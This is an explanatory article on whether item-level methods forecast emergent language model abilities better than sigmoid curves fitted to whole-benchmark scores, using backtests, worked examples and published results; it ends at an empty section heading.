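# Do question-level methods forecast the emergence of language model abilities better than curves fitted to whole-benchmark scores?

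## What is compared and how a retrospective test is scored

Language models improve as developers use more computation to train them, and some of the improvement is regular enough to forecast. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the most regular. Marin, the project that released the Delphi family of research models, recorded a forecast of its largest model's loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and used 300 times less compute than the large run. Test scores are harder to forecast. On some tests, every small model does no better than guessing, or gets almost nothing right, and then models a few times larger do well. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Developers want to predict the jump before paying to train the larger model, and safety teams want to know at what scale a dangerous ability might appear.

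One approach fits a single S-shaped curve to scores on the whole test and extends it to larger models. The other forecasts performance on the test's questions, separately or in groups, and adds up the results. Since many larger models already exist, researchers can compare the approaches retrospectively by hiding the larger models' scores, forecasting them from the smaller models' results, and checking the forecasts against the hidden scores.

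### Benchmarks, compute and emergence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. For example, one item in the arithmetic tests of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 models, is 556 plus 497, and the only answer marked correct is 1053. The benchmark score is the average mark over all items.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, estimate it with a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. Models differ in compute by factors of thousands, so forecasters work with log compute, the base-10 logarithm of the FLOPs. A model trained with 10²² FLOPs has a log compute of 22, and each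 additional unit means ten times the compute.

GPT-3's developers tested all eight sizes of the model on three-digit addition, showing each a few solved examples first. The six smallest models, up to 6.7 billion parameters, scored between 0.15% and 0.90%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80.4%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of the last two at 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 22.4 and 23.5 on a log₁₀ scale. A forecaster with only the first six scores would have had little reason to expect the largest model's score.

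Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion is an empirical claim about forecasting methods, which doesn't follow from the definition, and a retrospective test can check it.

The emergence point is the log compute at which a flat score begins to rise quickly. For GPT-3's addition, it lies between the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, at about 22.1 to 22.4. Real curves have no sharp corner, so researchers have to choose a rule for locating the point. Wu and Lo pick it by eye, placing it at 22.5 for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects), 22.8 for an arithmetic benchmark and 23.3 for questions in Persian. The point also varies by model family. On one arithmetic benchmark, Wei and colleagues place the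 jump at 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 and at 10²³ for Google's LaMDA, a difference of about 0.7 in log compute. The emergence point is therefore less precise in a test that pools several model families.

### One curve or many

An aggregate fit is one curve fitted to the average score over all items. When the curve is S-shaped it is an aggregate sigmoid fit, and the simplest version has two parameters:

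ŷ(x) = σ(a + bx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is log compute and ŷ is the forecast score, from 0 to 1. The curve reaches one half at x = −a/b, where its slope is b/4. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this curve as its baseline.

It must start at 0 and end at 1, which is awkward for a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing alone earns 25%, and for any benchmark on which scores level off below 100%. The more flexible version frees both limits:

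ŷ(x) = L + (A − L) · σ(a + bx), with 0 ≤ L ≤ A ≤ 1

L is the lower limit and A the upper one. The added freedom has a drawback, because scores from the flat stretch carry no information about A. A further variant by van Adrichem and colleagues takes the higher of this curve and a constant floor F, so the forecast is exactly flat until the sigmoid rises above F. The emergence point is where the two cross, which is x = (ln(F/(1 − F)) − a)/b when L = 0 and A = 1.

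Some aggregate fits use two steps. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes as traditional a method that first predicts loss from compute, then uses a sigmoid to predict the score from loss. The result is still one curve for the whole benchmark.

Item-level decomposition comes in several forms that share the same steps. The forecaster measures every item on every model in the fitting set, often with something finer than right or wrong. Next comes a choice: sort the items into groups that behave alike, or give each item its own parameters inside a common model. The forecaster then extrapolates the groups or items to higher compute and recombines them, usually by averaging, with a conversion back to accuracy if the measurements were in some other unit. Wu and Lo take the grouping route and extrapolate easy and hard questions separately. Truong and colleagues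 model each item:

ŷ(x) = (1/N) · Σⱼ σ(dⱼ(a + bx − zⱼ))

N is the number of items, zⱼ is the difficulty of item j, and dⱼ is how sharply that item separates strong models from weak ones. If all items had the same z and the same d, this formula would reduce to the two-parameter sigmoid above. Any advantage over that sigmoid must therefore come from differences among the items, or from the finer measurement and extra data used to fit the item parameters. If a comparison changes all of these at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

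### A backtest, step by step

A retrospective test of this kind is a backtest. GPT-3's addition scores are enough to run a crude one by hand.

1. Choose the cutoff, the amount of compute that separates the models used for fitting from the held-out models, whose scores the forecaster may not use. Put it between the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models.
2. Fit. A two-parameter sigmoid needs two points, so take the two largest models below the cutoff, which scored 0.75% (2.7 billion parameters) and 0.90% (6.7 billion).
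3. Forecast. The 175-billion-parameter model used about 26 times the compute of the largest fitted model, a ratio known as the extrapolation distance. Followed that far, the curve reaches 1.7%.
4. Score. The model actually got 80.4%, so the forecast missed by 79 percentage points.

Published backtests follow the same plan with more models and better fitting. In one, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the accuracy of the 10²³-FLOP model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The extrapolation distance is a factor of 1,000. The large model scored 25.9%, and the two-parameter sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low. They then repeated the test, raising the cutoff one model at a time, which shows how the error changes as the target gets nearer.

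Marin's loss forecast was a stricter test than a backtest because it was recorded before the result existed. In a backtest, the results are already available, so the forecaster has to keep them from influencing any choice, including how many groups to use and what shape of curve to fit.

### Vertical and horizontal error

The 79 points are a vertical error, the gap in percentage points between a held-out model's forecast and actual scores. The horizontal error is the gap in log compute between the forecast and actual emergence points. It is closer to what a safety team wants to know, which is how much earlier or later than expected the ability emerged.

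For small misses one converts into the other through the steepness of the curve:

vertical error ≈ slope × horizontal error

If a score rises 40 points per order of magnitude of compute, a forecast that misplaces the rise by a quarter of an order of magnitude will be off by about 10 points. That misplacement is a factor of 1.8 in compute, which is reasonable for a thousandfold extrapolation. GPT-3's addition score rises more steeply, by 72 points over the 1.13 orders of magnitude between the last two models, or about 64 points per order of magnitude on average. The same misplacement there would produce an error of about 16 points. Forecasters who locate the rise equally well will therefore have larger score errors on steeper benchmarks.

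The conversion assumes that the held-out model sits on the rise and that the forecast curve has the right shape. If the held-out model is still on the flat stretch or has already reached the upper limit, a forecast can misplace the emergence point without penalty. The conversion also fails for large misses. Suppose the emergence point is where the score passes 5%. The curve fitted in the hand-made backtest reaches that point about three and a half units later than GPT-3 did, a factor of more than 3,000 in compute. Multiplying that gap by the slope would give a vertical error of over 200 points on a 100-point scale.

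Horizontal error is also harder to measure. It requires a rule for where a rise begins, applied in the same way to forecast and data, and held-out models that are close together in scale. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so if a rise began in that gap, its true position would be uncertain by up to a whole unit. Van Adrichem and colleagues report vertical error, which requires only one held-out model and no such rule.

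### Fitting before the rise and fitting after it

If the cutoff in the GPT-3 example moves up by one model, the two largest fitted models have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and score 0.90% and 8.4%. A sigmoid through those two points forecasts 99.9% for the largest GPT-3 model. That is almost 20 points too high, but the forecast now includes a rise. Adding the one score of 8.4% changed the forecast from 2% to nearly 100%.

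Forecasting with models already on the slope is a different task from forecasting with only models from the flat stretch. In the first case, the forecaster knows that the ability is emerging and has to estimate how fast and how far it will rise. In the second, the forecaster has to predict whether a rise will come at all, and where. Wu and Lo object that earlier sigmoid-based forecasts usually include models past the emergence threshold in the fitting set, and so do not predict emergence. The objection is fair, so the first thing to check about any good backtest result is whether the cutoff lies before or after the emergence point.

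Scores near zero barely constrain a sigmoid, because the curve's steepness depends on ratios between tiny scores, and chance dominates those ratios. Suppose two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, each make 600 attempts at a benchmark's problems. The smaller model gets 1 right. The larger has a true success rate of 0.5%, so 3 correct answers would be typical, but 1 or 6 would not be very surprising. A sigmoid through the two scores, extrapolated to 100 times the larger model's compute, forecasts a score of 0.2% if the larger model got 1 right, 4% if it got 3, and 27% if it got 6, even though the models are the same in all three cases.

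A forecast can be too low or too high. In the GPT-3 example it was far too low. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, using parameter count as the measure of scale. The sigmoid rose to nearly 100% for the largest model, whose true score was 12%.

### The dispute over scoring

Part of the flat stretch may come from how answers are scored. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that emergence is largely a product of all-or-nothing scores. Under such scoring, a model that answers 376 to 100 plus 278 gets the same zero as one that answers −9.34. If a model must get four digits right, and gets each right independently with probability p, its accuracy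 is p⁴. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 6% to 66%. When the Stanford group gave credit digit by digit, the improvement on addition looked gradual. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, Schaeffer also produced an apparent jump in a vision model by scoring it similarly harshly.

Wei and colleagues had already granted some of this. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while accuracy was still flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not predict from the loss the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. *Quanta* quotes Wei's further reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*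 (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that still show a jump under finer scoring.

A forecaster can use a continuous metric, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, without deciding which side is right about what emergence is. Such a metric can change while accuracy stays at its floor, which gives the forecaster a trend to extrapolate. The forecaster must then convert the extrapolated metric back into accuracy, so the metric should track accuracy closely as well as change smoothly. These two requirements can conflict. Wu and Lo tried two versions of a probability-based score, and the one that rose more smoothly on the arithmetic benchmark was less closely tied to accuracy.

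## When splitting a benchmark into questions can improve a forecast

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones, and guessing never produces a correct answer. A model with log₁₀ compute x, measured from an arbitrary zero, answers an item correctly with probability σ(2(x − z)), where z is 0 for the easy items and 4 for the hard ones. Accuracy on each group follows a perfect sigmoid, and reaching 50% takes 10,000 times as much compute on the hard items as on the easy ones.

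The forecaster has three small models, at x = −1, 0 and 1. On average they score 6.0%, 25.0% and 44.2% on the whole benchmark. The target is the score at x = 3, an extrapolation distance of 100.

### Why one sigmoid fails

A two-parameter sigmoid becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), so a simple way to fit one is to draw the least-squares line through the converted scores. Here the log-odds are −2.76, −1.10 and −0.23. The line rises 1.26 per unit of x and reaches 2.42 at x = 3, which is a score of 92%. The true score is 56%, because a model of that size gets nearly all the easy items right but only 12% of the hard ones.

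The three log-odds already hint at the problem. They rise by 1.66 over the first step and 0.86 over the second, while a true sigmoid would rise equally over both. An identity in *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, explains the slowdown. A sigmoid with steepness β and current height s grows at the rate βs(1 − s). Averaging over items of equal steepness gives

growth rate of the average = β · [S(1 − S) − V]

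where S is the average score and V is the variance of the item scores around it. The more the items differ at a given moment, the slower the average grows. At x = 2 the easy items stand at 98%, the hard ones at 2% and the average at 50%. A single sigmoid of the same steepness would be gaining 50 points per unit of log compute at that height. The average is gaining 3.5.

An average of equally steep sigmoids with different midpoints is never a sigmoid, so fitting a gentler one doesn't solve this. Very weak models score close to zero on every question, so V is negligible and the average starts out as steep as the individual question sigmoids. In the middle it is much less steep, and no single β matches both stretches.

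A benchmark's average score can still come close to a single sigmoid. *EdgeBench* tracks how AI agents' scores rise with working time, not training compute, and its theorem requires the tasks' midpoints and steepnesses to cluster around common values. Individual tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over 134 tasks followed one sigmoid in log time almost perfectly for all five models tested. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours forecast the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point.

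The distribution of difficulties therefore matters more than whether they differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each benchmark one sigmoid and treats its steepness as a sign of how widely the tasks range in difficulty. That works when the difficulties are evenly spread. If the midpoints in the imaginary benchmark followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as before (both 2), the same fitting procedure would forecast 71% at x = 3, against a true score of 68%. The earlier 36-point miss comes from the gap between two clumps of items.

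Averaging can also change the type of curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines what happens when a model makes k attempts at each problem. On any single problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls exponentially with k. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls much more slowly, as a power law, if enough problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt. A forecaster also can't recover the individual curves from the average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist William Estes's warning about this problem in learning curves, that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same mean curve. In the worked example, the hard items contribute about 0.1 of the 44.2 points at x = 1, so the total shows no sign of a second rise.

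### Where the signal about hard items comes from

Splitting the benchmark gives the forecaster a good sigmoid for the easy items, but the small models will probably get too few hard items right to fit a curve to them. If each of the three small models answers every hard item once, they average 0.29 correct answers in total, and there is a 75% chance that they get none. Zero correct answers would be consistent with accuracy on the hard items rising at x = 4, at x = 8 or never.

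Without other evidence, the forecaster might assume that the hard group stays at zero. The forecast for x = 3 is then 50%, which is a big improvement on 92%. But an aggregate fit can do just as well, because a sigmoid with a free upper limit passes through all three scores and levels off at 50%. Both forecasts stay at 50% while the true score climbs to 94% at x = 5.

If each small model attempts every hard item 100 times, the largest gets about 25 of its 10,000 attempts right and the middle one about 3. A sigmoid through those two pass rates puts the hard group's midpoint at x = 3.8, close to the true value of 4.

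| Method | Score at x = 3 | Score at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 56% | 94% |
| One sigmoid from 0 to 100% | 92% | 99% |
| One sigmoid with a free upper limit | 50% | 50% |
| Two groups, no hard item answered correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Two groups, 100 attempts per hard item (25 and 3 right) | 57% | 96% |

The extra measurement locates the second rise, while the grouping only keeps the new signal separate. If each easy item also got 100 attempts, the largest small model would get about 8,800 of those attempts right, and that count would vary by about 32 in either direction by chance. In a combined total, this variation would hide the 25 correct answers on hard items. A backtest that gives the split forecast repeated attempts and the aggregate fit single attempts therefore compares different amounts of data as well as different methods.

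The example favors repeated sampling in two ways. First, all its hard items are equally hard, whereas on a real benchmark the 25 successes might come from two or three items and be weak evidence about the others. Second, guessing earns nothing in the example. On four-option questions, the largest small model's slight ability on the hard items would raise its score only from 25% to 25.19%, which is less than the standard error of 0.43 points on 10,000 attempts, so a continuous metric is better for such questions.

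### When splitting changes nothing

For one common method, splitting has no effect at all. Suppose the forecaster fits polynomials in x by least squares. Group k contains a share wₖ of the items and scores yₖₘ on model m, so the benchmark score of model m is yₘ = Σₖ wₖyₖₘ. A least-squares forecast at any x is a weighted sum of the observed scores:

ŷₖ(x) = Σₘ hₘ(x) · yₖₘ

The weights hₘ(x) depend on the compute of the fitted models, on the terms in the polynomial and on x. They do not depend on the scores. For a straight line through M models with average log compute x̄, for example,

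hₘ(x) = 1/M + (x − x̄)(xₘ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If every group uses the same models and the same terms, every group has the same weights. The size-weighted average of the group forecasts is then

Σₖ wₖŷₖ(x) = Σₖ wₖ Σₘ hₘ(x)yₖₘ = Σₘ hₘ(x) Σₖ wₖyₖₘ = Σₘ hₘ(x)yₘ

The last expression is the forecast from a single fit to the overall score, so combining the group forecasts gives the same result at every x, however the forecaster chose the groups. In the worked example, a straight line fitted to the easy items gives an impossible forecast of 164% at x = 3, and a line fitted to the hard items gives 0.5%. Their average is 82%, the same as the forecast from a line fitted to the overall scores.

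Splitting can improve a forecast only if the forecaster breaks one of the conditions. The forecaster can fit differently shaped curves to the groups, as Wu and Lo do with polynomials of different degrees for easy and hard questions, drop some items and use the rest to represent them, or use a non-linear model. Splitting made a difference to the sigmoids above because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Each option adds an assumption about the items, and a good forecast depends on that assumption being right.

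Economists have a related result for inflation, which is a weighted average of price changes for food, energy, services and so on. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, show that if a forecaster makes the best possible forecast of each component from the same information, the weighted sum equals the best direct forecast of the total. Component data can be valuable, but the forecaster can put them straight into a model of the total. In practice, many component models use only the component's own history, so the forecasts use different information and no longer add up to the forecast of the total, as *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) illustrates. Polynomial fits to a benchmark are closer to the case of shared information, since every group's forecast starts from the same variable, compute.

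### Better fit against more noise

The usual way to weigh a flexible method against a rigid one is to break up its expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is a forecast's average error, and variance measures how much the forecast varies with chance differences in the data. In the worked example with one attempt per item, the single-sigmoid forecast varies by only about 3 points, but it is 36 points too high.

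The two-group forecast is much less stable, even with 100 attempts per hard item. The 57% forecast assumed that the middle model got 3 attempts right. It would have been 53% with 5 right, 64% with 2 right, and 80% with 1 right, which happens 12% of the time. The typical error is roughly 10 points, which is worth accepting when the alternative is off by 36, but not on the benchmark with bell-curve difficulties, where a single sigmoid was off by less than 4.

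The 1983 abstract *Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* describes this trade-off for economic forecasts. Differences among the components favour forecasting them separately, while errors in the data or in the component models favour forecasting the total. Four decades of tests have not shown that either method is generally better. *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (Boaretto and Medeiros, 2023) lists studies supporting each. In its own tests on Brazilian inflation, summed component forecasts were about as accurate as direct forecasts of the total at many horizons.

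The number of parameters explains some of the variation. Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, forecast the combined money supply of Germany, France and Italy. In one version of the test, covering 1992 to 2007, adding up three separate national forecasts reduced the typical error one quarter ahead by 7% compared with forecasting the total directly. A joint model, which used each country's past to help predict the others, has many more parameters and reduced the error by only 0.2%. But for North American output from 2003 to 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis, separate forecasts were 6% worse than the direct forecast.

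Averaging forecasts for hundreds of items cancels out their errors if the errors are independent, but errors that the items share will remain. In their 2006 paper, Hendry and Hubrich also forecast euro-area inflation from five components, and a simple model of the total was the most accurate twelve months ahead. They cite earlier work by Hubrich, which found that unexpected shocks had pushed several components in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel. Benchmark items can share errors too. If one of the small models had unusually good training data, it will beat its expected score on most items, and averaging 200 item curves will not remove that error.

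Some methods use component data with less noise. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, recommend adding component data to a model of the total and then selecting or condensing the variables. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) analyses a method in which all components share one set of coefficients. Under its assumptions, this pooled method always beats a regression that uses only totals. It also beats estimating separate coefficients for each component, unless the components differ enough to justify the extra estimation error. The item response model of Truong and colleagues is similar in that all its items share one line from log compute to ability.

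A backtest may be too small to show which method forecasts better. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares a forecast of electricity costs built from their components with simpler direct forecasts. It finds no statistically significant difference, because holding data back left too little for the test. A backtest that holds out only one or two models has the same weakness.

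### Sorting items by noisy scores

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows which items are hard. On a real benchmark, the obvious way to find out is to look at the small models' answers. If the forecaster then fits curves to those same answers, regression to the mean distorts the result, because items that look unusually hard or easy on one noisy measurement tend to look less so on the next.

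Suppose four small models guess at random on 200 four-option questions, and the questions are then sorted by how many of the models got them right and split in half. On average, the four models will score 41% on the "easy" half and 9% on the "hard" half. A fifth model that also guesses will score about 25% on both halves, because the gap came entirely from the sorting.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticises psychology experiments for a similar mistake and gives the size of the effect:

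z(new) = r · z(sorting)

Here z is the distance from the average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two measurements. In a simulation with 200 people and a correlation of 0.28, the quarter who scored highest on one measure averaged 1.22 standard deviations above the mean on that measure but only 0.33 above it on the other. With pure guessing r is zero, so the top group's expected score on the second measurement is just the average. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error increases. This is a problem for forecasts of emergence, because right-or-wrong scores on the flat stretch are almost entirely error.

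When the forecaster extends the group curves to held-out models, the easy group's curve will tend to be too high and the hard group's too low. The least-squares identity guarantees that sorting leaves the combined forecast unchanged if the groups cover all the items and their curves share the same polynomial terms, but not if the curves have different shapes or items are dropped. Wu and Lo sort questions using the same models to which they then fit the curves. They report misses in these two directions and attribute them to the degrees of their polynomials, but the sorting could have contributed.

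Misfiled items can also obscure the results of repeated attempts at the hard ones. In the worked example, all three small models will get about 5 of the 100 easy items wrong on the first try, so a sort would put those 5 with the hard items. If the largest small model makes 100 new attempts at every item in that group, it will give more than 400 correct answers on the 5 easy items and about 25 on the 100 hard ones. A curve fitted to the group's total would mostly reflect performance on the 5 easy items.

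Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) gives the standard remedy, which is to use one baseline measurement to select subjects and another for the analysis, preferably from a different occasion so that the errors are less correlated. A benchmark forecaster could sort items by the answers of some small models and fit the curves to the answers of the others. Splitting the attempts of a single model would be easier, but both halves would share that model's quirks. Using separate models leaves fewer models for fitting.

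## How well curves fitted to whole-benchmark scores have forecast

Modelling questions separately takes extra measurements and can introduce new errors, so it is worth doing only if it forecasts better than a single curve fitted to whole-benchmark scores. In backtests, the typical error of single curves ranges from about 2 points to about 35, depending mostly on what the forecaster had to predict and which models were available for fitting.

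### Averages and single tasks

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) was an early systematic backtest. Owen used scores from eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and extrapolated to larger models. When extrapolating to models trained with ten times as much compute, forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 percentage points on average, though they were still more accurate than chance.

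The average is easier to forecast partly because the tasks' errors tend to cancel. If 23 tasks had independent errors of about 18 points each, the average would be off by roughly 18/√23, or about 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the tasks share some of their error, though the comparison is loose because Owen's two figures cover different sets of tasks.

The average also has a trend to extrapolate when many of its tasks don't. Scores on different tasks start to rise at different scales, so at any given cutoff some are probably already rising, which gives the average a slope. That slope is little help in predicting when a particular flat task will start to rise. A safety team worried about one dangerous ability needs the single-task forecast, so the 18-point error on single tasks matters more to it than the 6-point error on the average.

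Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went through 46 tasks one at a time, using results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published earlier. For each task they checked whether accuracy followed

accuracy = a · e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's loss on a sample of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted this form closely. On the rest, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

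Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and held out no models, so their 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. A sigmoid describes their sudden jumps better than their formula does, so a sigmoid forecast might do well on some of them. But a sigmoid can't change direction, and it has nothing to extrapolate on a task with no trend.

The same task can fall into different categories in different experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second. The projects differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, so a forecaster with only those models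 would have wrongly concluded that BoolQ was unpredictable.

### Many model families on one curve

Most forecasters can't train their own series of models, so they pool models that developers have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 models from 21 families. Their default cutoff was 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, the training compute of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 held out. They published their forecasts and then checked them against 20 models released afterwards. The largest, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly 450 times the cutoff.

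Ruan and colleagues tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With log compute as the input, a single sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of 11 points on unscrambling words, 14 on questions in Persian, 25 on three-digit subtraction and 35 on two-digit multiplication. (Root-mean-square error weights large misses more heavily, so it is at least as big as the average miss.) Ruan and colleagues suspect that compute is not comparable across model families. Two developers can use the same number of FLOPs and get models of very different ability because their data and methods differ.

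Their own method still fits one curve per benchmark, but it predicts from a measure of general capability instead of compute. They take each model's scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and find the three weighted combinations of those scores that capture about 97% of the variation between models. With these combinations as inputs, the four errors fell to 6, 6, 11 and 10 points.

This is a big improvement, but the forecast also uses more information. A held-out model's capability measure comes from its own scores on other benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained and tested the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note this limitation in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. A developer could first extrapolate the capability measure from compute within one family, where the relationship is close to linear, but that step would add error that the figures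 above don't include. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, also criticize the method for needing a separate coefficient for every pairing of family and benchmark, which they say makes it fit and predict poorly.

Even so, Ruan and colleagues cut the error on these four tasks by at least 40% without modelling individual questions. If a question-level method also uses a better measure of ability, comparing it with a plain compute sigmoid can't show whether any gains came from modelling questions or from the measure.

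Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, divided them into four groups by release date, and repeatedly fitted curves to the older groups to forecast the next one. They scored the forecasts only on frontier models, meaning those that no model with less compute (or an earlier release date, depending on the input) had beaten. A sigmoid in log compute had a root-mean-square error of 12 points, and a sigmoid in release date did about as well. The best of the six methods, with an error of 8 points, extrapolated a general capability score from the release date and then converted it into a benchmark score. The worst, with an error of 20 points, used compute to predict Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then converted that into a benchmark score.

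These rankings are shaky because there were few frontier models to score and some test periods lasted only two months. The split was also by date, so the extrapolation distance in compute was not fixed. The backtest does show that a pooled compute curve can miss by 12 points on models only a few months newer than the ones it was fitted to.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had data on thousands of models and asked an easier question. They fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, an estimate of what a well-tuned model can reach with that much compute. They checked the curve against models from the following period, but only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the test involved extrapolating in time but not in compute.

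On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the sigmoid curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a weak test, because a curve drawn at a score of 100% would also pass. Every model would fall below it, so the share would be off by exactly 2 points. The other measure, pinball loss, does penalise curves that are too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid did 21% better on pinball loss than a flat line that ignored compute.

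The old curve failed most clearly on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, where newer models kept scoring above it. In a related analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period of their data. Developers had become much better at tuning models after the main training run. A forecast based only on pretraining compute will miss a change like this, whether it uses one curve for the whole benchmark or one for each question.

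### One recipe, and a start above the floor

The best results come from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. This team at Apple trained its own models, with the same architecture and data mixture throughout and, for the main test, 20 word fragments of text per parameter. It fitted a curve with two parameters:

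−ln Q = A / C^α

Here C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Plotted against log compute, this is also an S-shaped curve, but it is lopsided. It rises fastest at a score of 37%, compared with 50% for the ordinary two-parameter sigmoid, and it approaches 100% more gradually than it leaves zero.

The team fitted the curve to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast models up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points and largest on GSM8K at 5.6 points. A more flexible curve with six parameters had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

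Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step approach, predicting a loss-like measure first and then accuracy from it. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used for the second step, against 1.5 for the direct method in the same comparison. A forecaster has to predict the larger model's loss, and the second step can magnify any error in that prediction, even though loss and accuracy are closely related. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities when trained on the same data, and the Apple team also found a close relationship.

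These results have limited bearing on emergence, because the team fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Weaker models' scores were too noisy and disturbed the fit. A forecaster using this method therefore already knows that the ability has begun to appear. The team acknowledges in its limitations that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond some amount of compute, which differs from task to task. That amount also depends on the training data. Models the team trained on C4, a collection of general web text, stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

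Forecasts of GPT-3's addition scores depend heavily on which models the curve is fitted to. Fitted to the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the two-parameter sigmoid forecast 99.9% for the largest model, which scored 80.4%. The Apple formula fitted to the same two points gives about 82%. Getting so close from two points takes some luck, but the formula's slower approach to 100% clearly helps. The better curve doesn't help if the cutoff is moved back by one model, because both fitted scores are then below 1% and show no sign of the rise. In that case, the Apple formula forecasts 1.6% and the sigmoid 1.7%.

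Ruan and colleagues had the same problem with the two arithmetic tasks, where their default cutoff left many fitted models with nearly perfect scores and made forecasting trivial. They lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the capability measure because it also tests arithmetic. They describe the remaining models as performing poorly.

The fitted curves allow a rough check on how poorly the models used for fitting scored. For a Llama-2 model trained with exactly the cutoff compute, the capability-based curve gives 2% on the Persian questions, 9% on word unscrambling, 16% on subtraction and 18% on multiplication. Scores on the two arithmetic tasks had therefore already begun to rise before the cutoff, and word unscrambling was probably a borderline case. Some of the fitted models must also have scored well above the Llama-2 curve. On subtraction, the compute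 sigmoid missed even the scores it was fitted to by about 10 points, which couldn't happen if they were all near zero.

The Persian questions are the best test of forecasting from very low scores. The cutoff was at a log compute of 22.9, and Wu and Lo place the emergence point at 23.3. The compute sigmoid predicted a slow rise, from 2% at the cutoff to 7% at ten times that compute and about 40% at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. Its error was 14 points, while the capability-based curve, which also started from 2%, had an error of 6 points. So a single curve can sometimes forecast emergence from very low scores, and it does better when its input is a measure of capability instead of compute. For three harder benchmarks, though, Ruan and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs to include more models with non-trivial scores.

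### The case for a single curve

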